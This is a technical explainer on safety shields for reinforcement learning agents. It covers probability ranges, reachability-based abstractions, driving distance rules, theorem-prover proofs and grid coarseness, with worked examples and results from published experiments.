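| Parallel betting, expected reward | 13–110 (21 s) | 25.4–31.7 (666 s) | over the limit | over the limit |

With separate ranges, the rover has no guaranteed chance of success, but a range for each formula guarantees almost 49 per cent and takes only slightly longer to compute. This method requires solving two optimization problems per formula, so it failed on the betting game, which has 185,209 different formulas. A range for each parameter is easier to derive but can be looser than the separate ranges, as it was for the aircraft. The designer can avoid this by always keeping the tighter of the two bounds.

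Replacing each formula with its range gives an ordinary interval MDP, so the budget shield could use it unchanged, although neither paper tests the combination. This would not help with the robot on ice, because p and 1 − p both range from 0.3 to 0.7 however carefully the designer derives the bounds.

### Choosing the ranges

An expert with limited time should work on the bounds that decide whether the shield allows an action, which are not always the obvious ones. In the first table, where the worst risk is 0.35, lowering the upper bound on a crash from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the worst risk only to 0.30, because the opponent moves the freed probability to the skid. To meet a tolerance of 0.20, the expert would have to either rule out a crash altogether or raise the lower bound for safe ground from 0.5 to 0.75. It may be easier to show that an action usually goes well than that it never ends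 in a crash.

The chain of four steps shows most clearly how a wide range restricts the agent. If the real chance of disaster is 0.02 per risky action, the agent could take all four with a total risk of 7.8 per cent, which is within the limit of 10 per cent. The robust shield has to allow for 0.05, so it permits little more than two. It doesn't permit more when the real environment turns out to be safer than the worst case.

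If the expert is overconfident and writes down exactly 0.02 when the real value is 0.05, the shield allows all four actions, and the total risk is 18.5 per cent. The shield's calculations would not reveal the mistake. Overly wide ranges are easier to notice because the agent earns little reward, or the designer finds that β(s₀) exceeds the permitted risk and no budget shield exists. In experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, ranges based on few samples were sometimes too wide for any shield to exist, and single estimates without a range led to violations.

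They also prove a bound on the reward that an agent can lose because of wide ranges. It applies if the ranges contain the real probabilities and leave the transition graph unchanged. Let η be the largest amount of probability that would have to move to turn the real distribution for any action into another one within the ranges. Compared with the best safe policy in the real environment, the loss is at most 2B times

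ε + ηH / (κ + ηH)

H is an upper bound on the expected number of steps until the run has either broken the rule or become permanently safe, and κ is the margin by which some policy stays below the permitted risk in the worst case. If the best case in the first table is the true one, η is at least 0.4. With H = 10 and κ = 0.05, the second term is then 0.99, and the theorem allows a loss of almost 2B, the largest possible difference between any two policies. With η = 0.0001, the term falls to 0.02. The bound shows that the loss vanishes as the ranges narrow to the true probabilities, but is of little use for the broad ranges an expert is likely to start with.

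The soundness theorem requires every range to contain the real probability, which is harder to achieve in a model with many ranges. An expert who is 99 per cent sure of each of 100 ranges, with independent errors, has a 37 per cent chance of being right about all of them. To be 95 per cent sure of all 100 without assuming independence, the expert must be 99.95 per cent sure of each.

Parameters reduce the number of judgments the expert has to make. The smallest aircraft model of Schnitzer and colleagues has 73,033 transitions but only 6 parameters. Parameters also make it possible to check for contradictions. If the expert added that communication from position C succeeds between 85 and 90 per cent of the time, no values of θ₁ and θ₂ would fit all three statements, so at least one of the ranges or formulas would have to be wrong. This conflict would not show up if each probability had its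 own separate range.

But the calculated risk can be too low if the designer's formulas are wrong. If the probability of slipping right is unrelated to p and as high as 0.7, the robot on ice may face a risk of 0.49 when the shield has calculated at most 0.25. A designer who is unsure whether two probabilities share a cause should therefore give them independent ranges.

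## How do known physical limits become a finite model?

An engineer who cannot predict how hard a car will brake on a given day may still know that its deceleration lies between two values. A car with speed v that brakes at a constant rate b stops after v²/(2b) metres. At 20 m/s, it needs 25 metres if b is 8 m/s² and 50 metres if b is 4 m/s². If the engineer knows only that b lies between these values, the shield must reserve 50 metres because the brakes may be at their weakest. A reaction time of one second adds 20 metres in either case. When b is actually 8 m/s², the shield reserves 25 metres more than the car needs.

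### Covering the reachable states with cells

The water tank's one-litre bands made its model finite. The same method works for several variables at once, such as position and speed:

1. Divide the range of each variable into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell.
2. For each cell and action, use the physical limits to compute a region that contains every possible next state.
3. Add a transition to every cell that overlaps this region.

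Suppose the cells are 10 metres long and 2 m/s wide. The car starts between 0 and 10 metres, moving at 18 to 20 m/s, and brakes for one second. It loses between 4 and 8 m/s, so its new speed is between 10 and 16 m/s. It travels at least 18 − 4 = 14 metres and at most 20 − 2 = 18 metres, so its new position is between 14 and 28 metres. These ranges overlap two position intervals and three speed intervals, so the model has six possible next cells.

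The result is a conservative abstraction that also permits some runs that cannot happen. For example, a car that can be at 28 metres at most falls in the cell from 20 to 30 metres, so the abstraction allows for it being at 30. The rounding error accumulates from step to step, and smaller cells reduce it.

The number of cells grows quickly with the number of variables. A car on flat ground has four variables (two position coordinates, heading and speed), and dividing each into 100 intervals gives 100 million cells. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes methods of this type for scaling poorly and often losing much precision.

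Some shields compute the reachable region during the run, from the current state alone, instead of dividing the state space into cells. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes such a shield for systems with disturbances and moving obstacles. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that if the region reachable under the agent's action extends beyond the safe states, an optimization adjusts the action until the region fits. A shield can also correct a whole path. In a driving example from *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025), the learned path ended outside the safe region for the next second, and the correction moved the entire path inside.

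According to Feng and colleagues, most methods that compute during the run guarantee safety only for a limited time ahead. That is enough if every plan ends with the vehicle at a standstill in a safe place, but not if a plan ends with it at full speed near a wall.

### A turning circle of 23 pixels

The simulated car in Alshiekh and colleagues' paper can move at most 3 pixels and turn at most 7.5 degrees per step. At these limits, it drives a full circle in 48 steps and covers 144 pixels, so its turning radius is 144/(2π), or about 23 pixels.

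The shield's input records only which sides of the car are less than 60 pixels from a wall. If the car drives straight at a wall and starts to turn as soon as this input changes, it may already have moved one step past the 60-pixel mark, leaving it 57 pixels from the wall. Turning parallel to the wall takes 12 steps and brings the car another 21 to 24 pixels closer, depending on whether it turns before or after it moves in each step. The car therefore stays at least 33 pixels from the wall.

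Alshiekh and colleagues do not derive the figure of 60 pixels, but it is generous. It is about 2.6 times the turning radius and leaves room for a complete U-turn, which takes 46 pixels. The spare distance has to allow for the length of the car and for corners, where turning away from one wall can bring the car closer to another.

The calculation assumes that the car turns by the full 7.5 degrees per step when the shield commands it. An upper limit on turning bounds where the car can go, but showing that it can escape requires a lower limit on how sharply it turns on command. In the simulator, both limits are 7.5 degrees. If a car on a wet road were guaranteed to turn only 3 degrees per step, its turning radius would be 57 pixels, and a warning at 57 pixels would leave no room for the car's length.

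### Planning with a simpler robot

The motion of a flying robot can involve a dozen or more variables, far too many to divide its possible states into cells. Engineers often plan with a much simpler model, such as a point that follows a smooth curve, and let a low-level controller steer the real robot along the plan. If they can prove a limit on how far the robot strays from the plan, the simple model is safe to use with a margin of that size.

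*Optimization Based Planner Tracker Design for Safety Guarantees* (2019) states the condition as

X̂ ⊕ O ⊆ X

X̂ is the set of states the planner may use, O is the set of possible tracking errors, and X is the set of safe states. The symbol ⊕ means adding every possible error to every state in X̂, and the condition requires all the results to be safe.

Suppose a robot 0.5 metres wide has to pass through a doorway 2 metres wide. The robot's centre must stay at least 0.25 metres from each side, which leaves a strip 1.5 metres wide. If the tracking error can be 0.3 metres to either side, the planner may use only the middle 0.9 metres. If the robot moves faster and the error can reach 0.8 metres, no usable strip is left and the planner has to find another route.

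*Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (Shao, Chao and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to reinforcement learning. Before training, it uses a known but uncertain model of the robot to compute the region that the real robot can reach while tracking any plan from a continuous family. The shield then uses this region to check plans during and after training. The error can also depend on the plan. *Safe, Aggressive Quadrotor Flight via Reachability-based Trajectory Design* (2019) computes a separate error set for each planned flight path instead of using a single worst case for all.

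Adding the margin can make a planner slower. *Parameterized Fast and Safe Tracking (FaSTrack) using Deepreach* (2024) compares four planners for a simulated car with six state variables. A planner without a guarantee hit obstacles in 7 of its 20 runs. The planners with an error bound never hit any, but they were all slower on average. Since the error bound grows with the planning speed, the paper's method plans fast in open space and more slowly near obstacles.

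In the other experiment, from *Goal-Reaching Trajectory Design Near Danger with Piecewise Affine Reach-avoid Computation* (2024), a drone had to fly between obstacles to a goal. Once the calculation included the tracking error, it no longer found any safe path from the area left of the leftmost obstacle. From the remaining starting points, the drone reached the goal without crashing. The extra computation took less than half a second.

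### A physical rule for driving

In traffic, the model must limit what other vehicles can do as well as one's own. If it let other drivers do anything physically possible, no state would be safe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing to prevent one of them from hitting it, so a car that had to avoid such situations would have to stay parked.

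Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, limits what the model's opponent may do to what a careful driver should reasonably expect. They wrote it for Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems. For a car that follows another, the rule makes three assumptions. The front car brakes at no more than a certain rate. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, and may accelerate at up to a certain rate during that time. After that, it brakes at no less than a certain rate. The minimum safe distance is

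d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's highest acceleration, b_min is its weakest braking, and b_max is the front car's strongest braking. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance.

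If both cars may brake at anything between 4 and 8 m/s², the rule uses both ends of the range, 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front car. With both cars at 20 m/s and a at 2 m/s², the distances are:

| Response time | Strongest braking of the front car | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| 1 s | no limit | 81.5 m |

Without a limit on how hard the front car can brake, the rear car has to treat the front car as a stationary wall. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that this would make normal traffic impossible. Assuming a lower maximum braking rate allows denser traffic, but the proof fails if a driver brakes harder than that. The researchers want regulators to choose the values, since these determine what drivers may assume about each other.

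When the distance falls below d, the rear car must keep within the acceleration limit during the response time and then brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again. The proof that it never hits the front car goes from one safe moment to the next. A collision can happen only after the distance becomes unsafe, and at that instant the cars are still d apart, which is by definition just enough for the prescribed response to work. With several cars nearby, the software computes an acceleration limit for each one and applies the strictest. This is valid because the rule never requires a car to speed up to protect the driver behind.

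Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prefer a hand-written rule to statistics partly because showing safety statistically would take so much driving. They estimate that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that it causes at most one death per billion hours, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. A rule can be checked by proof instead, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that the rule for distances along the road prevents collisions.

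### Proving safety on the equations

A theorem prover works directly with the equations of motion, so the designer doesn't have to divide the state space into cells. The shield is then a formula that covers infinitely many states.

Feng and colleagues explain the method with a train that must stop before a certain point, a distance d ahead. At each control cycle, which lasts at most T seconds, the driver either brakes at rate B or accelerates at rate A. Braking is always allowed. Accelerating is allowed only if

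v·T + ½·A·T² + (v + A·T)²/(2B) ≤ d

The left side is the distance the train needs if it accelerates for one whole cycle and then brakes to a stop. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety uses the same terms for the distance to a stationary car, and the same numbers again give 81.5 metres.

The proof uses an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout the run. Here the invariant is v²/(2B) ≤ d, which means the train can still stop in time if it brakes now. It serves the same purpose as the winning region. The prover has to show that the invariant holds after every cycle, whichever allowed action the driver chose, and that any train satisfying it has not passed the stopping point.

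### Leaving the limits as symbols

So far B is a fixed number, which a cautious designer must set low. Feng and colleagues let the designer do the proof with symbols and fill in their values while the agent runs.

In one version of the train, the actual acceleration is θ·u + φ, where u is the command and θ and φ are unknown. The formula for the shield contains a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. If the strongest braking command is B, the train is certain to brake at a rate of at least

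(lower bound on θ) · B − (upper bound on φ)

For example, let B be 5 m/s². If θ is at least 0.9 and φ at most 0.5, the guaranteed rate is 4 m/s², and the train needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If data later show that θ is at least 0.98 and φ at most 0.1, the rate rises to 4.8 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to about 42 metres. The proof already covers both cases.

From the designer's specification, the software generates a list of statements to prove, called proof obligations:

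- The invariant, together with the bounds, implies that the system is safe.
- The invariant still holds after any allowed action and the motion that follows it.
- At least one action is always available.
- Tighter bounds never make the invariant fail. Otherwise, learning something new could turn a safe state into one with no guarantee.
- Every rule for computing a bound from data is correct.

The method also handles an unknown that varies from place to place. On a hilly track, the slope adds an acceleration f(x) at position x. The designer knows that f never exceeds a limit F and changes by at most k per metre. In one experiment, the train started at 30 m/s with B = 4 m/s², F = 3 m/s² and k = 0.0025 per second squared. If the shield uses only F, the guaranteed braking rate is just 1 m/s², so the shield must allow 450 metres for the train to stop.

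Now suppose measurements show that f is at most 0.5 at the train's current position. Since the train stops within 450 metres in any case, f can rise by at most 0.0025 × 450 = 1.125 along the way, to no more than 1.625. The braking rate is therefore at least 2.375 m/s², and the train stops within 190 metres. Repeating the argument with 190 metres in place of 450 would tighten the stopping distance bound to about 149 metres, but the published shield applies the argument only once.

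### From noisy measurements to a bound

The sensor reports f with some random error. A measurement ωᵢ at position xᵢ equals f(xᵢ) minus an unknown error ηᵢ, so at the current position x

f(x) ≤ ωᵢ + k·|x − xᵢ| + ηᵢ

This inequality is the proof obligation for the inference step, and it involves no probability. The software handles the error afterwards. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then with probability at least 1 − ε

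f(x) ≤ Σ λᵢ·(ωᵢ + k·|x − xᵢ|) + z·σ·√(Σ λᵢ²)

The weights λᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1, and z depends on ε (z = 5.2 when ε = 10⁻⁷). Averaging over many measurements reduces the last term but raises the first, because it includes measurements from farther away.

Feng and colleagues tested two settings in which this trade-off has opposite results. The table shows how much the distance and the error add to the bound if the train takes a measurement every 30 metres and ε is one in ten million:

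| Setting | Latest measurement only | Average of the last 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Even track, noisy sensor (k = 0.00001, σ = 1) | 5.20 m/s² | 1.17 m/s² |
| Uneven track, precise sensor (k = 0.002, σ = 0.001) | 0.005 m/s² | 0.57 m/s² |

The designer's limit F was 2.5 m/s² in both settings, so on the even track a single measurement is usually worthless.

Each use of data carries a risk ε that the bound is wrong. The shield subtracts this risk from a fixed safety budget and skips the update when too little is left. Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of any violation is at most the initial budget.

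The agent can learn when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements. But it could also measure the same slope many times and keep only the most favourable results. To prevent this, the shield hides the measured values until the agent has chosen which ones to use, and never uses a measurement in more than one control cycle.

### The experiments

Feng and colleagues compared the adaptive shield with no shield and with a fixed shield that relied on the designer's limits alone. There were four simulated tasks. In the first, a train climbed the same hill again and again. In the second, the track changed in every episode. In the third, a robot had to find a bridge in the dark with a lamp, and in the fourth, an aircraft had to avoid an intruder. The figures are averages over three training runs:

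| Task | Score without shield | Score with fixed shield | Score with adaptive shield | Training crashes without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on changing tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on changing tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot and bridge | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft and intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

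Neither shield allowed a crash during or after training. The adaptive shield recovered most of the reward that the fixed shield lost, but only about half of it on the single hill.

The bridge task shows the difference between the fixed and adaptive shields most clearly. The fixed shield was never updated with the bridge's location, so it never let the robot cross, and the robot received a penalty of 0.1 for each of 50 steps. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

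In the aircraft task, the intruder may or may not follow the rules for avoiding collisions. Two independent signals indicate whether it does, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly classifying a non-compliant aircraft as compliant. The allowed risk per episode is one in ten million, so one signal is not enough. Both signals misclassify a non-compliant aircraft once in 100 million cases, which is within the limit.

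On the changing tracks, the best timing for the train's updates depended on the sensor's precision, as the trade-off predicts. Updating at every step scored 9.6 with the precise sensor but only 6.4 with the noisy one, while updating every 20 steps scored 8.5 and 8.7. Agents that learned their own timing scored 9.1 with both sensors, slightly below the best fixed schedule for the precise sensor and above it for the noisy one. These scores include a small bonus for each step with some budget left, so they do not measure speed alone.

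The choice of statistical inequality can determine whether data help at all. On the single hill, the measurement errors were uniformly distributed between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s². For an average of 20 measurements and a risk of one in ten million, Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the bounds on the errors, gives a margin of about 0.4 m/s², while Chebyshev's, which uses only their variance, gives more than 100 m/s². With Chebyshev's inequality, the adaptive shield scored 5.4, no better than the fixed one.

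The budget also has to be small. With the noisy sensor, a budget of 0.1 per episode led to 124 crashes during training, and a budget of 0.001 led to an average of 0.3. There were no crashes at one in 100,000 or below, but the score fell to 8.6 at one in a billion. Because the budget applies to each episode, the risk adds up over training. At one in ten million, the total risk over 4,000 episodes is up to 0.04 per cent.

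These guarantees depend on F, k and the distribution of the sensor's errors being correct, as they were in the simulations. The shield needs a separate run-time check of its equations to detect when any of these is wrong. The designer also has to prove the obligations, which numbered 32 across the four tasks. KeYmaera X proved 27 automatically or with trivial help, and Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can prove each of the other five in under an hour.

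## How coarse can the model be before the shield blocks everything?

As the model gets vaguer, the shield usually blocks a few more actions at a time because it has to keep a larger margin. But a slight increase in vagueness can also eliminate the winning region entirely, and then no shield exists. A finer grid restores the winning region in only some of these cases, so a designer needs to know what caused the loss.

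### Loosening the limits of the water tank

In the original tank, at most 2 litres flow in per second, and the agent may open the valve at any level below 93. If the engineer knows only that the inflow is at most 10 litres per second, this limit falls to 99 − 3 × 10 = 69, because opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, during which the level may rise by 30 litres. The limit for closing the valve stays at 4, because it depends only on the outflow.

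The table shows the effect of raising the upper limit on the inflow further. The last column covers the 588 combinations of a valve history and a one-litre band between 1 and 99 litres.

| Highest possible inflow per second | The valve may be opened below | Share of levels at which it may be opened | Share of states that are winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 litres | 93 | 94% | 98% |
| 10 litres | 69 | 69% | 94% |
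| 20 litres | 39 | 39% | 89% |
| 32 litres | 3 | 2% | 83% |
| 33 litres | nowhere | 0% | 0% |

The shield gradually blocks more actions as the model's maximum inflow rises to 32 litres per second, and at 33 it blocks all of them. Three seconds of inflow could then add 99 litres, so opening the valve is unsafe at every level. Closing the valve is also unsafe, because the tank eventually runs dry if the valve can never open again, and leaving it open for good makes the tank overflow.

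The lower limit on the inflow leaves much less room for error. In the original tank, an open valve supplies at least 1 litre a second and at most 1 litre a second flows out, so the level cannot fall while the valve is open. If the engineer guarantees an inflow of only 0.9 litres a second, the level can fall by 0.1 litres a second with the valve open and faster with it closed. An opponent who always picks the smallest inflow and the largest outflow can then empty a full tank in about 16 minutes, whatever the agent does.

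So no level is winning whenever the guaranteed inflow is less than the highest outflow. In the figures that Alshiekh and colleagues chose, the two are equal, so an engineer who cautiously lowers the guaranteed inflow from 1 to 0.99 ends up without a shield.

### When speed cells are too wide

A grid can make the shield block everything even if every physical limit is accurate. Suppose a car loses at least c metres per second in each step of braking, and the model records its speed in cells of width w. Standstill has its own cell. The other cells run from 0 to w, w to 2w and so on, each including its upper end.

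The fastest car in the cell from jw to (j + 1)w has a speed of (j + 1)w, and one step of the weakest braking reduces this to (j + 1)w − c. If c is at least w, the result is jw or less, so every car has left the cell. If c is less than w, the fastest car is still in the cell, and the model must include a transition from the cell back to itself.

The model doesn't record where in the cell the car was. After the step, the car can again be anywhere in the cell in the model, including at the top, so the opponent can repeat the transition forever. A fast car near the far end of its position cell also crosses into the next one during the step. The opponent can therefore move the car forward cell by cell until it hits the wall, while the agent brakes the whole time.

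A speed cell may be no wider than the speed lost in one step of braking (w ≤ c). With wider cells, the algorithm marks every state in which the car is moving towards a wall as losing, however far away the wall is.

If the brakes achieve at least 4 m/s² and a step lasts one second, the cells may be up to 4 m/s wide. If the agent decides ten times per second, each step removes only 0.4 m/s, and cells of 0.5 m/s are already too wide, so a faster controller needs a finer grid. Standstill also needs its own cell. If it shared one with slow speeds, the model could not represent that the car had stopped and would allow it to creep forward.

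Cells below the threshold can still cost the agent some freedom. With one-second steps and cells 3 m/s wide, the fastest car in a cell drops only into the next cell down, so the model can count on losing just 3 m/s per step. In general, it can count on w times the number of whole cells that fit into c. The table gives the stopping distance from 20 m/s if the model rounds the speed but not the position:

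| Width of speed cells | Speed loss the model can count on per step | Stopping distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 4 m/s | 50 m |
| 2 m/s | 4 m/s | 50 m |
| 2.5 m/s | 2.5 m/s | 74 m |
| 3 m/s | 3 m/s | 70 m |
| 4 m/s | 4 m/s | 50 m |
| 4.5 m/s | 0 | never stops |

Shields that tolerate some risk can end up blocking everything in a similar way. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) look for a set of states in which the agent can remain for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. They replace the continuous states with a lattice of points and allow for the error this causes. They model each transition probability as a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action, where each feature changes by at most L per unit of distance.

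Under these assumptions, the expected safety after one step differs by at most d·L·δ between two states a distance δ apart. A shield that subtracts this margin at each of N steps cannot certify a safety probability above 1 − N·d·L·δ, so it certifies nothing once N·d·L·δ exceeds the tolerated risk ε. With N = 10 steps, d = 4 features, L = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, every state must lie within 0.005 of a lattice point. Doubling the number of steps halves this distance.

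### Why splitting cells never hurts

In the table of speed cells, narrowing the cells from 4 m/s to 2 m/s and then to 1 m/s never lengthens the stopping distance, because each new cell fits inside an old one. Narrowing them from 4 m/s to 3 m/s does lengthen it, because some of the new cells span the boundary between two old ones.

Splitting cells in a conservative abstraction never removes a real state from the winning region or blocks an action that the shield previously allowed there. This holds if the abstraction has a transition from cell C to cell D under action a exactly when a can lead from some real state in C to some real state in D, and the designer recomputes the transitions by the same rule after the split. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) defines its grids this way.

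The proof takes all the new cells that lie inside old winning cells and shows that the agent can stay among them:

1. Each of these new cells is free of unsafe states, because the old cell around it was.
2. Let C′ be one of them, inside the old cell C, and let a be an action that the old shield allowed in C.
3. If a can lead from C′ to a new cell D′, then some real state in C′ can lead to some real state in D′. The first state also belongs to C and the second to the old cell D around D′, so the old model had a transition from C to D.
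4. The old shield allowed a, so D was winning, and D′ is one of the new cells in the collection.

The agent can therefore stay in the collection forever. The winning region is the largest set of safe cells with this property, so it contains the whole collection.

Step 3 fails if a new cell overlaps more than one old cell. For example, the new speed cell from 3 to 6 m/s lies partly in the old cell from 0 to 4 m/s and partly in the one from 4 to 8 m/s, so it can have transitions that neither old cell had alone. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 60 metres from a wall, is in a winning state with 4 m/s cells but in a losing state with 3 m/s cells, even though the 3 m/s grid is finer.

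The proof also requires the time step to stay the same and the transitions to be exact. Software often overestimates where the system can go from a cell, so the estimate for a small cell may include a transition that the coarse model ruled out. The designer can discard that transition if the coarse model was conservative, meaning that it included every transition that can happen.

### What grid size costs in practice

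Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, such as a ball hitting the ground or a valve switching. Könighofer and colleagues note that no algorithm can compute a maximally permissive shield for every hybrid system, so practical methods either simplify the dynamics or accept a stricter shield.

Brorholt and colleagues used a bouncing ball as the main example in their 2023 study. Every tenth of a second, the agent may hit the ball, but a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. The safety rule requires the ball to keep bouncing, and the agent is penalised for every hit. Computing the exact transitions between cells is hard even here, because a bounce removes a random share of the ball's speed.

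The researchers therefore compared two approximations. The reachability tool JuliaReach computes a region that contains every possible next state, so its shield is safe by construction. Their own method places a few evenly spaced points in each cell, runs a simulation from each one, and records the cells where the simulations end.

On the same grid of 3.6 million cells, JuliaReach took 41 hours and sampling with four points per variable took 19 minutes. JuliaReach divides each tenth of a second into smaller time steps. With steps of 0.002 seconds, it took over 24 hours and classified the starting state as unsafe. It found a shield that covered the start only with steps of 0.001 seconds. Both runs used the same grid, so a coarse reachability calculation can also make the shield exclude the starting state.

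The sampling method produced similar results on three other tasks. In one, a car follows another as closely as it can. In the second, an electrical converter raises 10 volts to 15 and has to stay within half a volt. In the third, a pump keeps the volume of oil in a tank within limits. To test each shield, a random agent acted under it for a million runs:

| Task | Cells | Computing time | Result |
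|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 190,000 | 2 min | starting state unsafe |
| Car | 1.5 million | 13–36 min | no violations |
| Oil pump | 280,000 | 3 min | starting state unsafe |
| Oil pump | 1.1 million | 32 min to over 5 h | no violations |
| Converter, 2 points per variable | 310,000 | 41 s | no violations |
| Converter, 3 or 4 points per variable | 310,000 | 2–4 min | starting state unsafe |
| Converter | 1.7 million | 4–18 min | no violations |

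For the car, halving the width of the cells gave eight times as many cells and turned an unusable shield into a working one. The study tested no grids in between, so it does not show how abruptly the shield becomes usable.

### Sampling is not proof

Sampling can hide the fact that a grid is too coarse for a usable shield, as it did on the converter's smallest grid. With two sample points per variable, the method found a shield, but with three it discovered more transitions and the shield no longer covered the starting state. The first shield existed only because the simulations had missed some transitions, which is the dangerous kind of error in a transition graph.

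That shield still caused no violations in a million runs. Brorholt and colleagues suggest that an abstraction is often robust to small errors in its transitions, since each cell stands for many states. They also found that three points per variable were enough to predict more than 99 per cent of randomly sampled transitions of the ball. But the ball's shield failed in testing when they used 900,000 cells and only two points per variable.

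The tests used a random agent because a trained one may have learned to stay safe without the shield's help. This is a sensible way to test the shield as a whole, but it is less effective at finding a rare gap where reward is high, to which a reward-seeking agent might return repeatedly.

The researchers have since built the method into a tool, which Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Uppaal Coshy*. Designers can now shift the grid and choose a different cell width for each variable, so they can make speed cells narrow without shrinking the position cells. The tool simulates a random sample of outcomes instead of covering them systematically, and Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss rare behaviour unless the user asks for enough repetitions.

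For the bouncing ball, the tool used a grid of 1.43 million cells and took 218 seconds. A coarser grid gave a stricter shield, or one that allowed no action anywhere. None of 10,000 test runs with a trained agent was unsafe, so the probability of a violation in a two-minute run is below 0.053 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence.

How the shield treats states outside the grid also affects its permissiveness, since it is hard to say how high or how fast the ball may go. The designer can count all of these states as safe or as unsafe. If they count as unsafe, the shield forbids the agent to hit a ball that is already fast. Counting them as safe allows more actions, but the designer has to be sure that no danger comes from outside the grid.

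A fine grid doesn't have to produce a large shield. Neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, so the tool merges them into bigger rectangles after solving the game. This reduced the ball model from 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions, and a converter model from 136,800 cells to 571 regions. The merged shield allows exactly the same actions as the original, so it could fit on a small device, although building it still requires computing the fine grid first.

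### Choosing better coordinates

Sometimes a coarse grid fails because its cells have the wrong shape. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a point that circles a disc-shaped obstacle at the centre of a plane. The point keeps the same distance from the centre, so if it starts outside the obstacle, it never hits it.

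On a square grid with cells one unit wide, every cell is losing. Each cell contains points at different distances from the centre, so the model lets the opponent drift inwards a little at every step, just as it could keep the braking car fast. Describing the same plane by angle and distance from the centre removes the drift. The distance never changes, so no cell outside the obstacle leads into it, and the calculation of unsafe cells ends after one pass.

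They tried the idea on three tasks. In the first, a satellite can move inwards or outwards as it circles and has to avoid several obstacles. The second is the bouncing ball, for which they replaced height with mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in the air. The third is a cart that balances a pole:

| Task | Cells in the original coordinates | Cells in the new coordinates |
|---|---|---|
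| Satellite | 176,400 | 27,300 |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 |
| Cart and pole | 900 | 400 |

The satellite's shield took 10 seconds to compute instead of 161. It was also less strict near the central obstacle, where the original grid had wrongly ruled out a wide ring of states. For the ball, Brorholt and colleagues report 1.3 seconds instead of 19 minutes. The 19 minutes match the 2023 run on 3.6 million cells, so the real saving is probably smaller.

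A poor choice of coordinates can also make the shield block everything. Energy and speed worked for the ball, but with energy and height every cell was losing, because those two values determine how fast the ball is moving but not whether it is going up or down.

For the pole, the researchers knew of no quantity that stays constant. A 20 × 20 grid of the pole's angle and rate of rotation left no winning cells, so they ran the backward calculation for only three rounds. They then fitted a curve to the middle of the rough outline of the remaining cells and measured the rate of rotation from this curve instead of from zero. With the new coordinate, 20 × 20 cells were enough. The three-round calculation guarantees safety for only three steps, but this is harmless because they used it only to find the coordinate and then ran the full calculation.

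### Refining only where the opponent cheats

Making every cell smaller wastes effort where the coarse grid already works. A more selective method is to check whether the real system could behave the way it does in the opponent's winning plan. If it could not, the plan is spurious and exists only because the grid is too coarse.

*Abstractions and sensor design in partial-information, reactive controller synthesis* (2014) describes a way to check whether a danger is genuine. The software lays out the opponent's plan as a tree with a branch for each way the game may go. For a safety rule, this tree is finite. The software turns the tree into a formula that is true if some real run follows the plan, and passes it to a logic solver. If the solver finds a solution, the danger is genuine.

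*Counterexample-guided Planning* (2012) builds the whole abstraction from such checks. Its algorithm starts with a model that merges nearly all the states. Whenever the opponent wins by a spurious plan, the algorithm splits an abstract state that made the plan possible and solves the game again. It stops when the agent wins or the opponent has a genuine plan.

The speed cells show how little splitting may be necessary. Each cell is 4.5 m/s wide, and a braking car loses at least 4 m/s per step. The opponent's plan is to keep the car in one cell forever. A real car can stay there for one step if it starts in the top 0.5 m/s of the cell, but two steps remove at least 8 m/s, more than the cell's width, so the plan is spurious.

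Splitting each cell 0.5 m/s below its top is enough to repair the model. A braking car in the upper part now moves to the lower part, and one in the lower part leaves the original cell. The model therefore guarantees a loss of at least 4.5 m/s every two steps. This is still less than the real car loses, but the collapse has become a gradual decline.

No amount of splitting helps the tank whose guaranteed inflow is too small. The opponent's plan there is to supply 0.9 litres and take out 1 litre every second, which a real tank within the stated limits could do. The check compares the plan only with these limits, so if the actual tank never behaves that badly, the designer needs tighter limits, not a finer grid.

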